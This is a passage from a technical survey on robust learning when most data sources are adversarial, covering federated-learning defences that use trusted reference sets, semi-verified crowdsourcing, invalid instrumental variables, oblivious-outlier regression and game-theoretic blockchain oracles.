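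A larger reference set reduces the random part of the mismatch. If the set is biased, part of it remains at any size.

### Tests against a majority

Shestakov and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten participants who held equal random shares of the data. The table shows each method's best accuracy over 200 rounds. Grad-BANT used messages of half the normal size, while the other methods used full-size ones. The last column gives the highest accuracy among the other methods tested.

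| Attack | Attackers | Grad-BANT | FLTrust | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.0% | 76.7% | 92.8% |
| Training on flipped labels | 60% | 86.2% | 70.4% | 89.7% |
| Reversed gradients | 60% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 89.2% |
| Random gradients | 40% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 90.1% |
| Honest average, slightly shifted | 60% | 53.9% | 10.0% | 90.3% |
| Honest average, reversed | 70% | 82.7% | 10.1% | 70.0% |

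FLTrust's accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, under three of the five attacks. One of those three involved only 40% of participants, so a rule that doesn't rely on a majority isn't automatically robust.

Grad-BANT had the best result against the largest group of attackers, but it performed badly under two other attacks. Sending a slightly shifted average is the practical counterpart of sending (1, 1), since the shifted average mostly agrees with honest gradients. Flipped labels and reversed gradients seem to be milder tests. Variants of centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the average and uses no trusted data, had the best results against them.

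An organisation with a reference set could also ignore the participants and train on that set alone. The next table compares this with 100 rounds of Grad-BANT when 60% of participants train on flipped labels.

| Reference images | Reference set alone, best | Grad-BANT, best | Grad-BANT, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7% | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| 500 | 43.9% | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 62.2% |
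| 1,500 | 60.9% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 65.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for this comparison. With 1,500 reference images, Grad-BANT's best accuracy is 84.0% in the table but 91.3% in the text. With 100 images, it is 84.4% in the table and 89.4% in the text. The table's figures fit the other results better, since Grad-BANT reached only 86.2% under the same attack even over 200 rounds, and a run with no attackers reached only 91.0%.

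Even on the lower figures, the participants' data raised the best accuracy by 56 percentage points with 100 trusted images, although most participants were attacking. The best accuracy slightly overstates the method's performance, because reaching it requires knowing when to stop training. With 1,000 trusted images or fewer, accuracy had dropped by 16 to 22 points by the last round. One possible reason is that a model eventually fits a small reference set almost perfectly, after which the reference gradient carries little information about other images.

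### Other uses of a reference set

In the loss-based clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues, participants send trained models instead of gradients. The server computes each model's loss on the reference set, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group.

Kritharakis and colleagues say that one honest participant is enough. They support this with an argument about a simpler version that keeps only the model with the lowest reference loss. That model does at least as well on the reference set as any honest one. If the reference loss is never more than δ away from the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest models' average, however many participants attack. Averaging the whole low-loss group is riskier, because if one attacker sends a model with a loss of 1,000, every other model may end up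 in that group, including those of subtler attackers.

The tests included at most five attackers among ten participants, all with similar data. Three attacks each lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 67.0% to between 64.9% and 65.5%. But the server had about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each participant had. Kritharakis and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of a model trained on those images alone, so the tests don't show how much the participants contributed.

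FedGuard, the method of Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a participant has really done the training. It uses membership inference, usually a way to breach privacy. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so their confidence can reveal what was in the training data. The server sends every participant a few trusted images, and each participant adds 100 copies of them to its data. A model trained honestly should then be very confident about those images, while tampering tends to lower that confidence.

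The server first trains 100 models of its own on the trusted images, some normally and some with simulated attacks. It uses these models to train a classifier that detects tampering from how far a model's predictions on the images differ from an honest model's. In each round, the server averages only the models that pass this test.

Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 participants, 90% of whom attacked in seven ways at once. In the table, the accuracy before the slash is for participants with similar data, and the accuracy after it is for participants with very different data.

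| Dataset | FedGuard | FLTrust | Averaging, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.2% / 92.9% | 26.2% / 27.4% | 98.6% / 97.3% |
| Clothing | 87.9% / 84.3% | 23.6% / 46.6% | 90.0% / 85.9% |
| Traffic signs | 97.8% / 87.3% | 3.3% / 0.3% | 99.9% / 99.2% |

The reference set was 0.01% of each dataset, or about seven digits and five traffic signs. Five images can't represent 43 kinds of sign, but FedGuard uses them only to detect tampering, while FLTrust needs them to show how to improve the model. The comparison is unfair to FLTrust, which normally gets about 100 images but received the same few in this test. On the traffic signs, an older rule that keeps the models with the lowest reference loss did about as well as FedGuard (97.8% and 86.7%), but the server had to supply the number of attackers.

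One weakness of FedGuard is that every participant receives the trusted images, so attackers know which predictions the server will examine. The tests didn't cover this, because none of the seven attacks was designed to keep those predictions intact.

BR-DRAG, the method of Xiao and colleagues, corrects suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. It rescales each update to the length of the server's own and turns it towards the server's direction. The more the two disagree, the further it turns the update. In the two-parameter example, with their setting, the honest gradient hardly changes. Attacker B's (10, 10) becomes (0.75, 0.60), and attacker A's (−5, 0) becomes (1, 0), the same as the server's reference gradient. The average of the three corrected updates is about (0.91, 0.27).

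So an attacker whose update directly opposes the server's ends up supporting the reference direction. If nearly all participants did this, the method would amount to training on the 3,000-image reference set alone, an alternative that Xiao and colleagues didn't test. Their theorem allows any share of attackers but assumes that honest updates agree with the reference direction on average.

With 30% of participants sending reversed updates, BR-DRAG was 9.8 or 13.4 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust on CIFAR-10, depending on how unevenly the data were spread. Xiao and colleagues report that training with BR-DRAG still converged when 60% of participants were attackers, the highest share tested, while methods based on a form of median deteriorated severely.

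### When the reference set is biased

All of these methods except FedGuard use the reference set to guide what the model should learn, so a gap in the set can reduce an honest participant's influence. Suppose the reference gradient is still (1, 0), but an honest participant sends (0, 1) because its images belong to a class that the reference set lacks. Its score in Grad-BANT is −0.1, so the server ignores it. FLTrust would also give it a weight of zero.

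Shestakov and colleagues measured the effect with 1,500 reference images and 60% of participants training on flipped labels.

| Reference set | Best accuracy | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Converted to greyscale | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Heavily distorted | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 5 of the 10 classes | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| 2 of the 10 classes | 16.0% | 10.2% |

Missing classes did much more harm than changes in appearance, which had a limited effect. A model that recognised only two classes, both perfectly, would get 20%, so with two classes in the reference set, the server learned practically nothing from the honest participants about the other eight. A representative set of 100 images gave far better results than a set of 1,500 from two classes.

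BR-DRAG keeps part of an update that disagrees with the reference set. It would turn the honest update (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), whereas FLTrust would discard it. Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from their reference set and found that accuracy fell but stayed above that of FLTrust with a complete set. The severity of this test is unclear because they give the dataset as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in the text but as CIFAR-10 in the figure caption. Errors in the reference set also matter. When they corrupted 5% of it, BR-DRAG did about as well as FLTrust with a clean set.

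A reference set that represents the participants' combined data may still match few participants individually. When Shestakov and colleagues gave participants very different mixes of classes, Grad-BANT's accuracy under a label-flipping attack fell from 86.2% to 74.2%.

### Local and outsourced reference sets

Rassou and Gonzalez address this problem by giving each group of similar participants its own reference set. People in one state, for example, may write alike even if people across the country don't. Their method, FoggyTrust, uses an intermediate server to run FLTrust within each group and a central server to combine the results.

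They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants in ten groups. Within each group, half of every participant's images came from the same class, and the group's reference set had the same bias. Under two attacks on the direction of the updates, the method reached 48% and 52% accuracy, compared with about 32% for FLTrust. Under flipped labels, it reached 50%, compared with 53% for FLTrust. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that the scores leave less room for error when a group has only ten members.

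FoggyTrust needs more trusted data, since every group had its own 100 reference images. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided a single set of 100 among the ten groups, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96% to 79% even without an attack. On photographs from wildlife cameras in three African landscapes, plain averaging beat both FLTrust and FoggyTrust, with or without attackers. At most 20% of participants attacked in these experiments, so they don't show whether local reference sets help against a majority.

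The server may also have no suitable data, because privacy rules can prevent it from collecting any. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *FL-OA* that the server hire another organisation that has a reference set. The server sends every update to this auditor, which computes its own update from the reference set, scores the forwarded updates against it and returns the results.

An auditor's data may resemble the participants' data even less than the server's would. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier auditing scheme. They respond by changing how participants train, so that honest updates differ less from one another, and by comparing only the most important parameters. The first change works only for participants who follow the instructions, and neither adds classes that the auditor's data lack. The scheme also assumes that the auditor is honest, since a dishonest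 one could give the attackers all the weight.

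## How small can the honest minority be when each rater judges only a few items?

In federated training, every participant sends a full update, which the server can compare with its own, but a customer in a market survey may rate only ten of 10,000 products. If the learner knows the right answers for 100 products, about 90% of customers will have rated none of them, so the learner can't check customers one by one.

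Meister and Valiant studied this case in a 2017 paper, revised in 2018. Their model has n items, each with a true answer of yes or no, and each rater judges r random items. A share α of the raters are honest, and each of their answers is independently wrong with probability at most p < 1/2. The other raters may answer in any way and may coordinate. The learner is also given the true answers for k random items, which makes this a semi-verified problem. It must return answers for all n items, with at most a share ε of them wrong.

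### The smallest honest share

With enough raters, recovery is possible if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r,

and impossible otherwise. With ten items per rater, the threshold is 1/1024 if honest raters never make mistakes, and about 1/357 if they are wrong 10% of the time.

| Items per rater | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.28% | 3.5% |

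With one item per rater and no mistakes, the formula gives the usual barrier of one half. Every further item then halves the threshold.

Mistakes by honest raters raise the minimum size of the honest minority, but having each rater judge more items offsets this. But Zeng and Shen's guarantee doesn't cover any honest minority whose members are wrong 10% of the time.

To see why nothing works at the threshold, take any set of r items. An honest rater gets all of them right with probability (1 − p)^r. A particular pattern of answers with j mistakes has probability p^j(1 − p)^(r−j), which is no higher. If α equals 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the honest raters' fully correct answers make up a share

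α(1 − p)^r = 1/2^r

of all answers to these items, and their other patterns make up at most that much each. There are 2^r possible patterns, so the dishonest raters can top up every pattern to exactly 1/2^r. To do so, they give each pattern with j mistakes with probability

(1/2^r − αp^j(1 − p)^(r−j)) / (1 − α).

None of these probabilities is negative, and they add up to 1 over all patterns, so the dishonest raters can carry out this plan. Whatever the truth is, the answers then look as if every rater had tossed a coin for each item, so the dataset contains no information about the truth.

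For example, if each rater judges two items and honest raters make no mistakes, the threshold is a quarter. If the true answers are yes and no, the honest quarter answers yes–no. The dishonest raters split evenly among yes–yes, no–yes and no–no, so each of the four patterns comes from 25% of the raters. If α is smaller, the dishonest raters can still make the four patterns equally common by sometimes giving the correct one.

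### Ruling out patterns

Above the threshold, the correct pattern always has a share above 1/2^r. For each set of r items, the learner therefore rules out every pattern that at most 1/2^r of the set's raters gave. With enough raters, the learner keeps the correct pattern and rules out at least one other, because the 2^r shares add up to 1 and so can't all be above 1/2^r.

These exclusions are the constraints in a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), where the learner looks for answers to all n items that violate none of the constraints. The dishonest raters can influence which constraints there are, but they can't rule out the true answers.

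But there may be several solutions. Suppose each rater judges two items, 30% of raters are honest and make no mistakes, and the true answer to every item is yes. If the dishonest raters always answer no, a majority vote gets every item wrong. Since 30% of raters answer yes–yes and 70% answer no–no, the learner can rule out the two mixed patterns. That leaves two solutions, all yes and all no, and knowing the true answer to one item is enough to choose between them.

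Pairs are the simplest case of the general algorithm. If the learner has ruled out the combination of yes for item x and no for item y, then a yes for x implies a yes for y. The learner has ruled out at least one combination for every pair, so for every other item y, at least one of the two answers to x settles y. One answer to x therefore settles at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic answer and the opposite one the pessimistic answer.

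The learner provisionally gives every item its pessimistic answer and checks the known items.

- If all the known items agree, it accepts the provisional answers. Had more than 5% of them been wrong, 90 random known items would all have agreed with a probability of less than 1%.
- If a known item disagrees, its optimistic answer is the true one, and that settles at least half of the other items.

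Either way, at least half of the items now have answers. The learner repeats the procedure on the rest, and after six rounds at most 1.6% of the items are left. It can guess the answers to those.

When r is 3, the learner first has to turn its rules about triples into rules about pairs. If it has ruled out yes–yes–no for items x, y and z, then yes–yes for x and y settles z, which must also be yes. The pair x, y has four possible patterns, and each other item is settled by at least one of them, so some pattern settles at least a quarter of the other items. The learner provisionally assumes that this pattern is false. After doing this for every pair, it can continue as before.

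Some of these provisional rules may be wrong, so the learner needs known items at each stage. If a known item contradicts its provisional answer, the learner uses its true value and the rules about pairs to work out new answers for many other items, then checks those against known items. If one of these answers is also wrong, the learner has found two known items whose true pattern it had provisionally excluded. That pattern settles at least a quarter of the other items, and these answers are reliable because the rules about triples came directly from the ratings. For larger r, the learner works down to single items and back up in the same way, one item at a time.

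Even so, the learner can't expect to get every item right. Suppose again that each rater judges two items, 30% are honest and every true answer is yes, but that the dishonest raters divide evenly between yes–no and no–yes. The learner can then rule out only no–no, so any one item could still be a no. If one were, the dishonest raters could adjust their answers to produce the same dataset. The learner would notice only if it already knew the answer to that item, so it would have to know most of the answers to be fairly sure of finding the no.

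### How many known answers and how many raters

The number of known answers needed doesn't depend on n, but it is of order 4^r/ε, where r is the smallest number of items that meets the threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for ε = 5% that is 320 answers when r is 2 and about 21 million when r is 10. The number of answers needed can therefore easily exceed the number of items.

Meister and Valiant also prove that far fewer known answers are enough in principle, roughly 700 for r = 10 and a 1% chance of failure, again ignoring constants. They show that every solution is close to one of a limited number of candidates. For r = 2 and ε = 0.1, at most about 24,000 candidates are needed, whether there are a thousand items or a billion. The known answers can then be used to choose the best candidate. But this approach seems to take at least n^r steps, while the other algorithm's running time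 is only proportional to n.

A learner needs fewer trusted answers if it can ask many raters the same question and remove those who get it wrong. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) trains a classifier this way with a single trusted answer if about 40% of raters are perfect, and with order 1/α trusted answers in general, where α is the fraction of perfect raters.

The number of raters needed is the bigger obstacle. The learner needs enough ratings of every set of r items, which takes about n^r raters. With 100 items and r = 10, there are 17 trillion such sets, more than 2,000 for every person on Earth. The threshold of 1/1024 therefore describes what is possible in principle.

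An honest share of 30% is less demanding, because rules about pairs are enough if honest raters make no mistakes. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 items. To be 99% sure that the correct pattern exceeds 25% for every pair, the learner needs about 1,800 raters to judge each pair, or 9 million raters in total if each judges two items. If each rater judges ten items, and so covers 45 pairs, about 200,000 raters are enough.

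That is still far more than most projects have. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists 14 real crowdsourcing datasets with between 38 and 677 workers. Several have 100 tasks and only 38 workers.

The learner would need far fewer raters against a weaker adversary. The algorithm uses ratings for only a small fraction of the sets, so if the learner can assign items to raters, it needs to collect only those ratings. The number of raters needed then grows almost in proportion to n. This works only if the dishonest raters' answers about one set don't depend on which other sets the learner asks about.

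The algorithm might also need fewer raters if it followed longer chains of deductions. Meister and Valiant say that for pairs, this reduces the number of random pairs needed from order n² to order n^(3/2). They doubted that any efficient algorithm could succeed with rules for fewer than n^(r/2) sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (2023) later reached about that number for puzzles that are partly random and partly adversarial, and *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) deals with fully random ones. Neither result carries over directly, because here an adversary influences the rule for every set.

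### Fewer raters, more items each

An earlier result needs only about as many raters as items, but each rater has to judge far more items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a learner who wants to find the best items, a share β of the total, using ratings between 0 and 1. The learner also rates some items personally, to distinguish honest raters from dishonest ones who copy their behaviour with the items shuffled.

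The method uses a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and marks each rater's top items. Honest raters largely agree, so their rows should be nearly identical. The learner fills in the missing entries to fit the ratings, while limiting how many different kinds of row the grid can contain. It then averages the rows that agree best with its own ratings. Each row can mark only a share β of the items, which stops spammers from gaining influence by rating half the items highly.

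The table compares the two methods, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The 2016 results are for equal numbers of raters and items, and the 2018 results are for honest raters who make no mistakes.

| | Grid method, 2016 | Ruling out patterns, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Items per rater | 1/(βα³ε⁴) | log₂(1/α), rounded down, plus 1 |
| Number of raters | n | n to the power of the number above |
| Known answers | 1/(βε²) | 1/(α²ε) |
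| Meaning of ε | Loss in average quality of the chosen items | Share of wrong answers |
| Items per rater if α, β and ε are all 0.1 | 100 million | 4 |

Meister and Valiant quote the 2016 bound as 1/(α³ε⁴), which leaves out β. If there are more items than raters, the number of items each rater must judge is also multiplied by the ratio of items to raters. No ordinary dataset could meet a requirement of 100 million items per rater, but Steinhardt and colleagues thought their bound could probably be improved. The formula they hoped for would require about 2,300 in the same case.

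*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) reduced a similar factor from 1/α³ to 1/α², up to a logarithm, for finding communities in networks. It gave no efficient algorithm, but the result suggests that the 1/α³ factor may not be necessary for ratings either.

The grid method probably can't handle honest shares as small as those Meister and Valiant allow. If each rater judges only r items, a grid with r basic kinds of row can fit any ratings exactly. Meister and Valiant conclude that such methods are unlikely to work when the honest share α is below 1/r. With ten items per rater, 1/r is a tenth, about a hundred times the threshold of 1/1024.

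### The views of one group in an unlabelled survey

In the market survey described at the beginning of this report, a company could hire a few students to rate some of the products, treat their ratings as the known answers, and recover students' views on nearly all the other products. It could later use ratings from another group to recover that group's views from the same survey.

If the company decides in advance which products the hired students will rate, it can concentrate the survey on pairs that include those products. With 10,000 products and 320 known answers, it would then need ratings for about 3 million pairs instead of 50 million. Other customers are unlikely to tailor their answers to the choice of pairs, so the weaker adversary is a reasonable assumption here. But a company that already has a survey with randomly assigned products can't reduce the number of ratings this way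 afterwards.

The model also requires students to agree with one another more than real students might. If 70% of students like a product, the true answer is yes and p is 0.3. With four products per customer, students would have to make up more than 26% of the survey, compared with 6.3% if they all agreed. A few hired students may also misjudge what most students think, so the company would need several opinions on each product. If arts students and science students have different tastes, their answers aren't independent, and the theorem no longer applies.

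Medical records pose a further problem because the theorem recovers only yes-or-no answers. If 20% of people with a rare mutation have a condition and 5% of other people do, the answer is no for both groups, so the algorithm would miss the difference.

Meister and Valiant reported no experiments. Since then, no one appears to have tested their method on real surveys or reduced the number of raters required in their exact model.

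## When can one answer be recovered without any trusted data?

Meister and Valiant's method needs some known answers. A learner that has none can recover a single answer only if there is some limit on what the corrupted sources do. Suppose ten sources report a number, and the four honest ones report 7, the correct answer. If the other six make separate mistakes and report 2, 3, 5, 9, 11 and 12, the most common answer is 7. If all six report 9, the most common answer is wrong. Picking the most common answer therefore works with four honest sources out of ten, provided that no four of the others agree on a wrong number.

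### Scattered errors and the plurality rule

Economists and epidemiologists study a formal version of this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. Comparing people with more and less schooling is misleading, because family background affects both schooling and earnings. The researcher can use an instrument, a variable that shifts schooling but has no other connection with earnings. Growing up near a college is a popular choice. If it adds half a year of schooling and 3.5% to earnings on average, the estimated effect of one year is 3.5% divided by 0.5, or 7%.

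An instrument with some other connection to earnings is invalid. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding*, point out that people who grow up near a college may also meet more employers and join more job-preparation programmes. If this adds another 1% to earnings, the ratio becomes 4.5/0.5, or 9%. In general, instrument j gives the ratio

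Γⱼ/γⱼ = β + πⱼ/γⱼ.

Here γⱼ is the instrument's association with schooling, Γⱼ is its association with earnings, β is the true effect of schooling, and πⱼ is the part of Γⱼ that doesn't come from schooling. All valid instruments have πⱼ = 0, so they give the same ratio Γⱼ/γⱼ, which is β. Each instrument therefore acts like one of the ten sources.

Guo and colleagues consider only instruments that shift schooling. They prove that β is identifiable exactly when the valid instruments outnumber every group of invalid ones with the same πⱼ/γⱼ. This condition, called the plurality rule, holds for five instruments with ratios of 7, 7, 9, 12 and 15 if the first two are valid. The median ratio is 9, which is wrong. Earlier methods based on the median need more than half of the instruments to be valid, and here only two of the five are. If the fourth ratio were 9 instead of 12, two invalid instruments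 would share a ratio, and the rule would fail because the two valid ones would no longer outnumber them.

Ratios estimated from real data contain sampling error, so even valid instruments never give exactly the same ratio. Guo and colleagues handle this with a vote. The thresholds below are for a sample of 10,000 people and fewer than 10,000 instruments.

1. The researcher drops every instrument whose estimated γⱼ is less than about 4.3 standard errors from zero.
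2. Each remaining instrument j votes on the others. The researcher provisionally takes its ratio as the true effect and works out what πₖ would then be for every other instrument k, which is Γₖ − (Γⱼ/γⱼ)γₖ. Instrument j votes for k if this is within about 6.1 standard errors of zero.
3. The researcher keeps the instruments with votes from more than half of the voters. If there are none, the researcher keeps those with the most votes.

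In the example, each of the two valid instruments gets two votes, one from itself and one from the other. Each of the remaining three gets only its own vote.

With few instruments and a large enough sample, this method selects the valid instruments whenever the plurality rule holds. Its confidence intervals are then as narrow as if the researcher had known which instruments were valid. In simulations where most instruments were invalid, it did better than the median and another method that relies on a valid majority.

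The required sample size depends on how far apart the errors are. If two invalid instruments have ratios of 9.0 and 9.1, a small sample can't separate them, and each will count as support for the other. *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments* (2021) therefore states a stricter rule for finite samples, which counts invalid instruments as agreeing if their errors differ by less than a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. An instrument with a very small error can also pass as valid.

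The data can sometimes show that the plurality rule fails. If two groups of instruments tie for the largest, the valid instruments can't outnumber every other group. But a single largest group doesn't confirm the rule. The ratios 7, 7, 9, 12 and 15 could arise because the true effect is 7 and the first two instruments are valid, or because the true effect is 9 and those two share an error of −2. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher needs some knowledge of how the errors arise. Agreement between instruments is more convincing when they have little in common. The distances to the nearest two-year and four-year colleges could easily share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence.

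### Errors that ignore the inputs

In linear regression, the learner must return a list of candidate answers if an unrestricted corrupter controls most of the data. The problem is much easier if the corrupter is oblivious, in the strict sense that it chooses all the errors before the inputs are drawn.

Suppose there is one input x, the true coefficient is 7, and each output is y = 7x + error. A share α of the errors lie between −1 and 1, and these belong to the honest observations. The rest can be any size. Dividing each output by its input gives

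y/x = 7 + error/x.

If x follows a standard Gaussian, it is positive half of the time. The corrupter chose the error without knowing the sign of x, so a corrupted ratio is equally likely to be above or below 7. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.1, about 4,500 corrupted ratios fall on each side, give or take 47. The 1,000 honest ratios cluster around 7 and far outnumber that imbalance, so the median of all 10,000 ratios falls inside the honest cluster. If the honest errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the median typically differs from 7 by about 0.12.

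d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, extend this to many inputs. Their fast algorithm takes such a median for each input separately, subtracts the resulting predictions from the outputs, and repeats the process on fresh data. It takes about as long as reading the dataset, but it needs an upper limit on the size of the coefficients.

Their main result doesn't need that limit. It concerns the Huber loss, an old alternative to squared error. If r is the gap between an output and its prediction, the loss is

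r²/2 if |r| ≤ 2, and 2|r| − 2 otherwise.

In ordinary least squares, an observation influences the coefficients in proportion to the size of its residual, r, so an error of a million can outweigh all the uncorrupted data. With the Huber loss, that influence stops growing once r reaches 2.

This cap is enough because the pulls of the corrupted observations mostly cancel. At the true coefficients, each one points in a random direction, since the inputs are random and the error ignores them. With n observations and d inputs, the pulls add up to a length of only about √(dn). The αn honest observations resist any move away from the true coefficients, with a force of about αn times the distance moved. The two balance at a distance of about

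√(dn)/(αn) = √(d/(α²n)).

For Gaussian inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues prove that the estimate is this accurate, up to a constant factor, once n is at least a constant times d/α². No method can improve the error or the required n by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, with d = 100 and α = 0.1, the guarantee starts at about 10,000 observations, and the error falls to about 0.1 with a million. A 2014 analysis of the same estimator needed d²/α² observations for any guarantee, which is a million in this example.

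Halving α quadruples the number of observations the learner needs for the same accuracy. If the learner knew which observations were honest, it would need only twice as many.

d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers*, reduce the cost of having many inputs when only k of the d coefficients differ from zero. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The error is then of order

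√(k log d/(nα²)),

and the number of observations needed is of order k log d/α². With 10,000 inputs, of which ten matter, and α = 0.1, that is about 9,200 observations instead of a million. Halving α still quadruples the requirement.

The same paper gives a method for recovering a square table in which most entries are wrong. If every row of the true table is a multiple of a single row, the share of correct entries must be at least on the order of 1/√n for a table with n rows, or about 1% for 10,000 rows. Missing entries can be treated as wrong, so the method could in principle fill in a table of raters' scores for items. But the errors must be independent across entries and equally likely to be positive or negative, and colluding raters would violate this condition.

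### When errors are not oblivious enough

Oblivious errors can't depend on the input, which excludes some faults that the word "oblivious" seems to cover. A broken sensor that always reports 0 has the same output for every input, but if the true value is 7x, its error is −7x, so the error depends on x. If 90% of the sensors are stuck at 0, most of the data lie on the line y = 0, and the estimated coefficient will be close to 0.

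Errors can also bias an estimate even when they don't depend on the inputs. Estimating an average temperature is a regression with a constant input. If 90% of the thermometers read 10 degrees too high, the errors don't cancel, and the estimate is about 10 degrees too high. For inputs that aren't random, d'Orsi and colleagues therefore assume that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero.

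Their theorem for such inputs also requires the information about each coefficient to be spread over many observations. Suppose an input is zero in all but five observations. Only those five contain information about its coefficient, and with α = 0.1, there is a 59% chance that all five are corrupted.

A corrupter who sees the inputs can defeat the method by setting y to 9x in 90% of the observations. D'Orsi and colleagues note that against such an adaptive adversary, recovery is again impossible once half the observations are corrupted, and that even below half, the error can't shrink to zero unless the corrupted share does too.

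The learner could detect this attack, because after it fits a coefficient of 9, the honest tenth of the data has errors of about −2x, which depend on the input. But a more careful corrupter can pass any such test. Suppose the inputs lie between −4 and 4, and the honest tenth of the data follows y = 7x with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The corrupter can make the full dataset look like y = 9x with errors spread evenly between −10 and 10. At any given input, the honest tenth of the outputs fills a band of width 2, exactly a tenth of the full range of width 20, and the corrupter fills the rest.

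The errors around 9x are then symmetric and independent of the inputs, and a tenth of them lie between −1 and 1, so the dataset fits the oblivious model perfectly with the wrong coefficient. A test can therefore sometimes refute obliviousness but can never confirm it. The assumption is most credible when the researcher knows how the errors arise, for example when interference adds random noise to a signal.

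### Attackers who want to be paid

Some attackers have a reason to limit how much they corrupt the data. Blockchain applications often need a number that the blockchain can't produce itself, such as a market price or the result of a long computation. A smart contract, a program that runs publicly on the blockchain, requests the number from outside machines (nodes) and pays them if it accepts their reports. An attacker might profit from a wrong number, but it earns nothing and has no influence if the contract rejects the reports.

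*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) analyses this situation as a game between a data collector and an attacker. The simplest case has two nodes. One is honest and reports the true value with an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The other belongs to the attacker, who knows the true value and can report anything. The collector doesn't know which is which.

The collector first commits to a threshold t. If the two reports differ by at most t, it accepts both and uses their average as its estimate. Otherwise it rejects both. The attacker sees the threshold before choosing its report, because the contract's code is public. An equilibrium is a threshold that gives the collector the best result when the attacker responds in its own best interest.

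Two honest reports can differ by up to 2, so t = 2 seems a natural choice. The collector then always accepts if the attacker stays within 1 of the truth. If the attacker moves further out, to a distance z, the chance of acceptance falls to (t + 1 − z)/2, but the error is larger if the collector accepts.

In the main example, the collector's payoff is 25 times the chance of acceptance minus the mean squared error. The attacker's payoff is the logarithm of the mean squared error plus three quarters of the logarithm of the chance of acceptance. The table compares the natural threshold with the equilibrium.

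| Threshold | Attacker's distance from the truth | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 37% | 2.10 | about 7 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 81% | 10.07 | about 10 |

The higher threshold increases the chance of acceptance because the attacker gains proportionally less by risking rejection. At t = 2, the safe distance of 1 produces a mean squared error of 0.33. Moving out to 2.26 makes the error six times as large, so the attacker accepts a 63% risk of rejection. At t = 6.75, the attacker can safely go out to 5.75 and cause an error of 8.35. Moving out to 6.14 raises the error by only about a fifth, so the attacker accepts much less risk.

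The threshold also limits the error. The honest report is within 1 of the truth, and the average is within t/2 of the honest report, so an accepted estimate is never off by more than 1 + t/2. That is 2 for the lower threshold and about 4.4 for the higher one. This limit holds for any attacker, rational or not. The attacker's wish to be paid affects only how often the collector gets an estimate. The symmetry argument doesn't rule out this guarantee, because the collector may decline to answer.

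When the two sides' interests conflict too strongly, the collector never gets an answer. In another example, the attacker loses little from rejection and the collector cares mostly about accuracy. The collector then chooses t = 2, and the attacker moves so far out that the reports never agree, so the chance of acceptance falls to zero.

### Fake identities and unknown motives

On an open network, an attacker can easily create a thousand fake nodes, which would swamp a median or a plurality vote. A tutorial by Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, also called *Game of Coding* (2026), explains why the extra nodes don't help the attacker in this setting. With more than two nodes, the collector accepts if the highest and lowest reports differ by at most t, and it uses their midpoint as its estimate, so the reports in between have no effect.

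The attacker also does best by supplying only one of the two extreme reports, which takes a single node. Suppose the truth is 0, the honest node reports 0 and the attacker reports 6, so that the estimate is 3. If a second fake node reports −0.5, the estimate falls to 2.75, and the wider gap between the extremes makes rejection more likely.

But extra honest nodes don't always help the collector. The collector doesn't know how many honest nodes there are, so it sets its threshold as if there were only one. The attacker knows the number and adjusts its report accordingly. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues cite one example in which more honest nodes raised the collector's payoff and another in which they lowered it.

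To find the equilibrium, the collector has to know what the attacker wants. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) removes this requirement. The collector tries each of a range of thresholds many times and records how often it accepts. It never learns the true value, so it can't measure its error, but it can calculate the error from the acceptance rate. This works because an attacker who values both error and acceptance will cause the largest error possible at its chosen chance of acceptance, whatever its exact payoff. At t = 2, for example, an acceptance rate of 37% implies a mean squared error of 2.10. The collector can therefore estimate its own payoff for each threshold and choose the best one.

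The proof assumes that the attacker maximises its payoff in each round without thinking ahead. An attacker who planned ahead could behave differently during the trial period to steer the collector towards a bad threshold. The 2026 tutorial lists this as an open problem.

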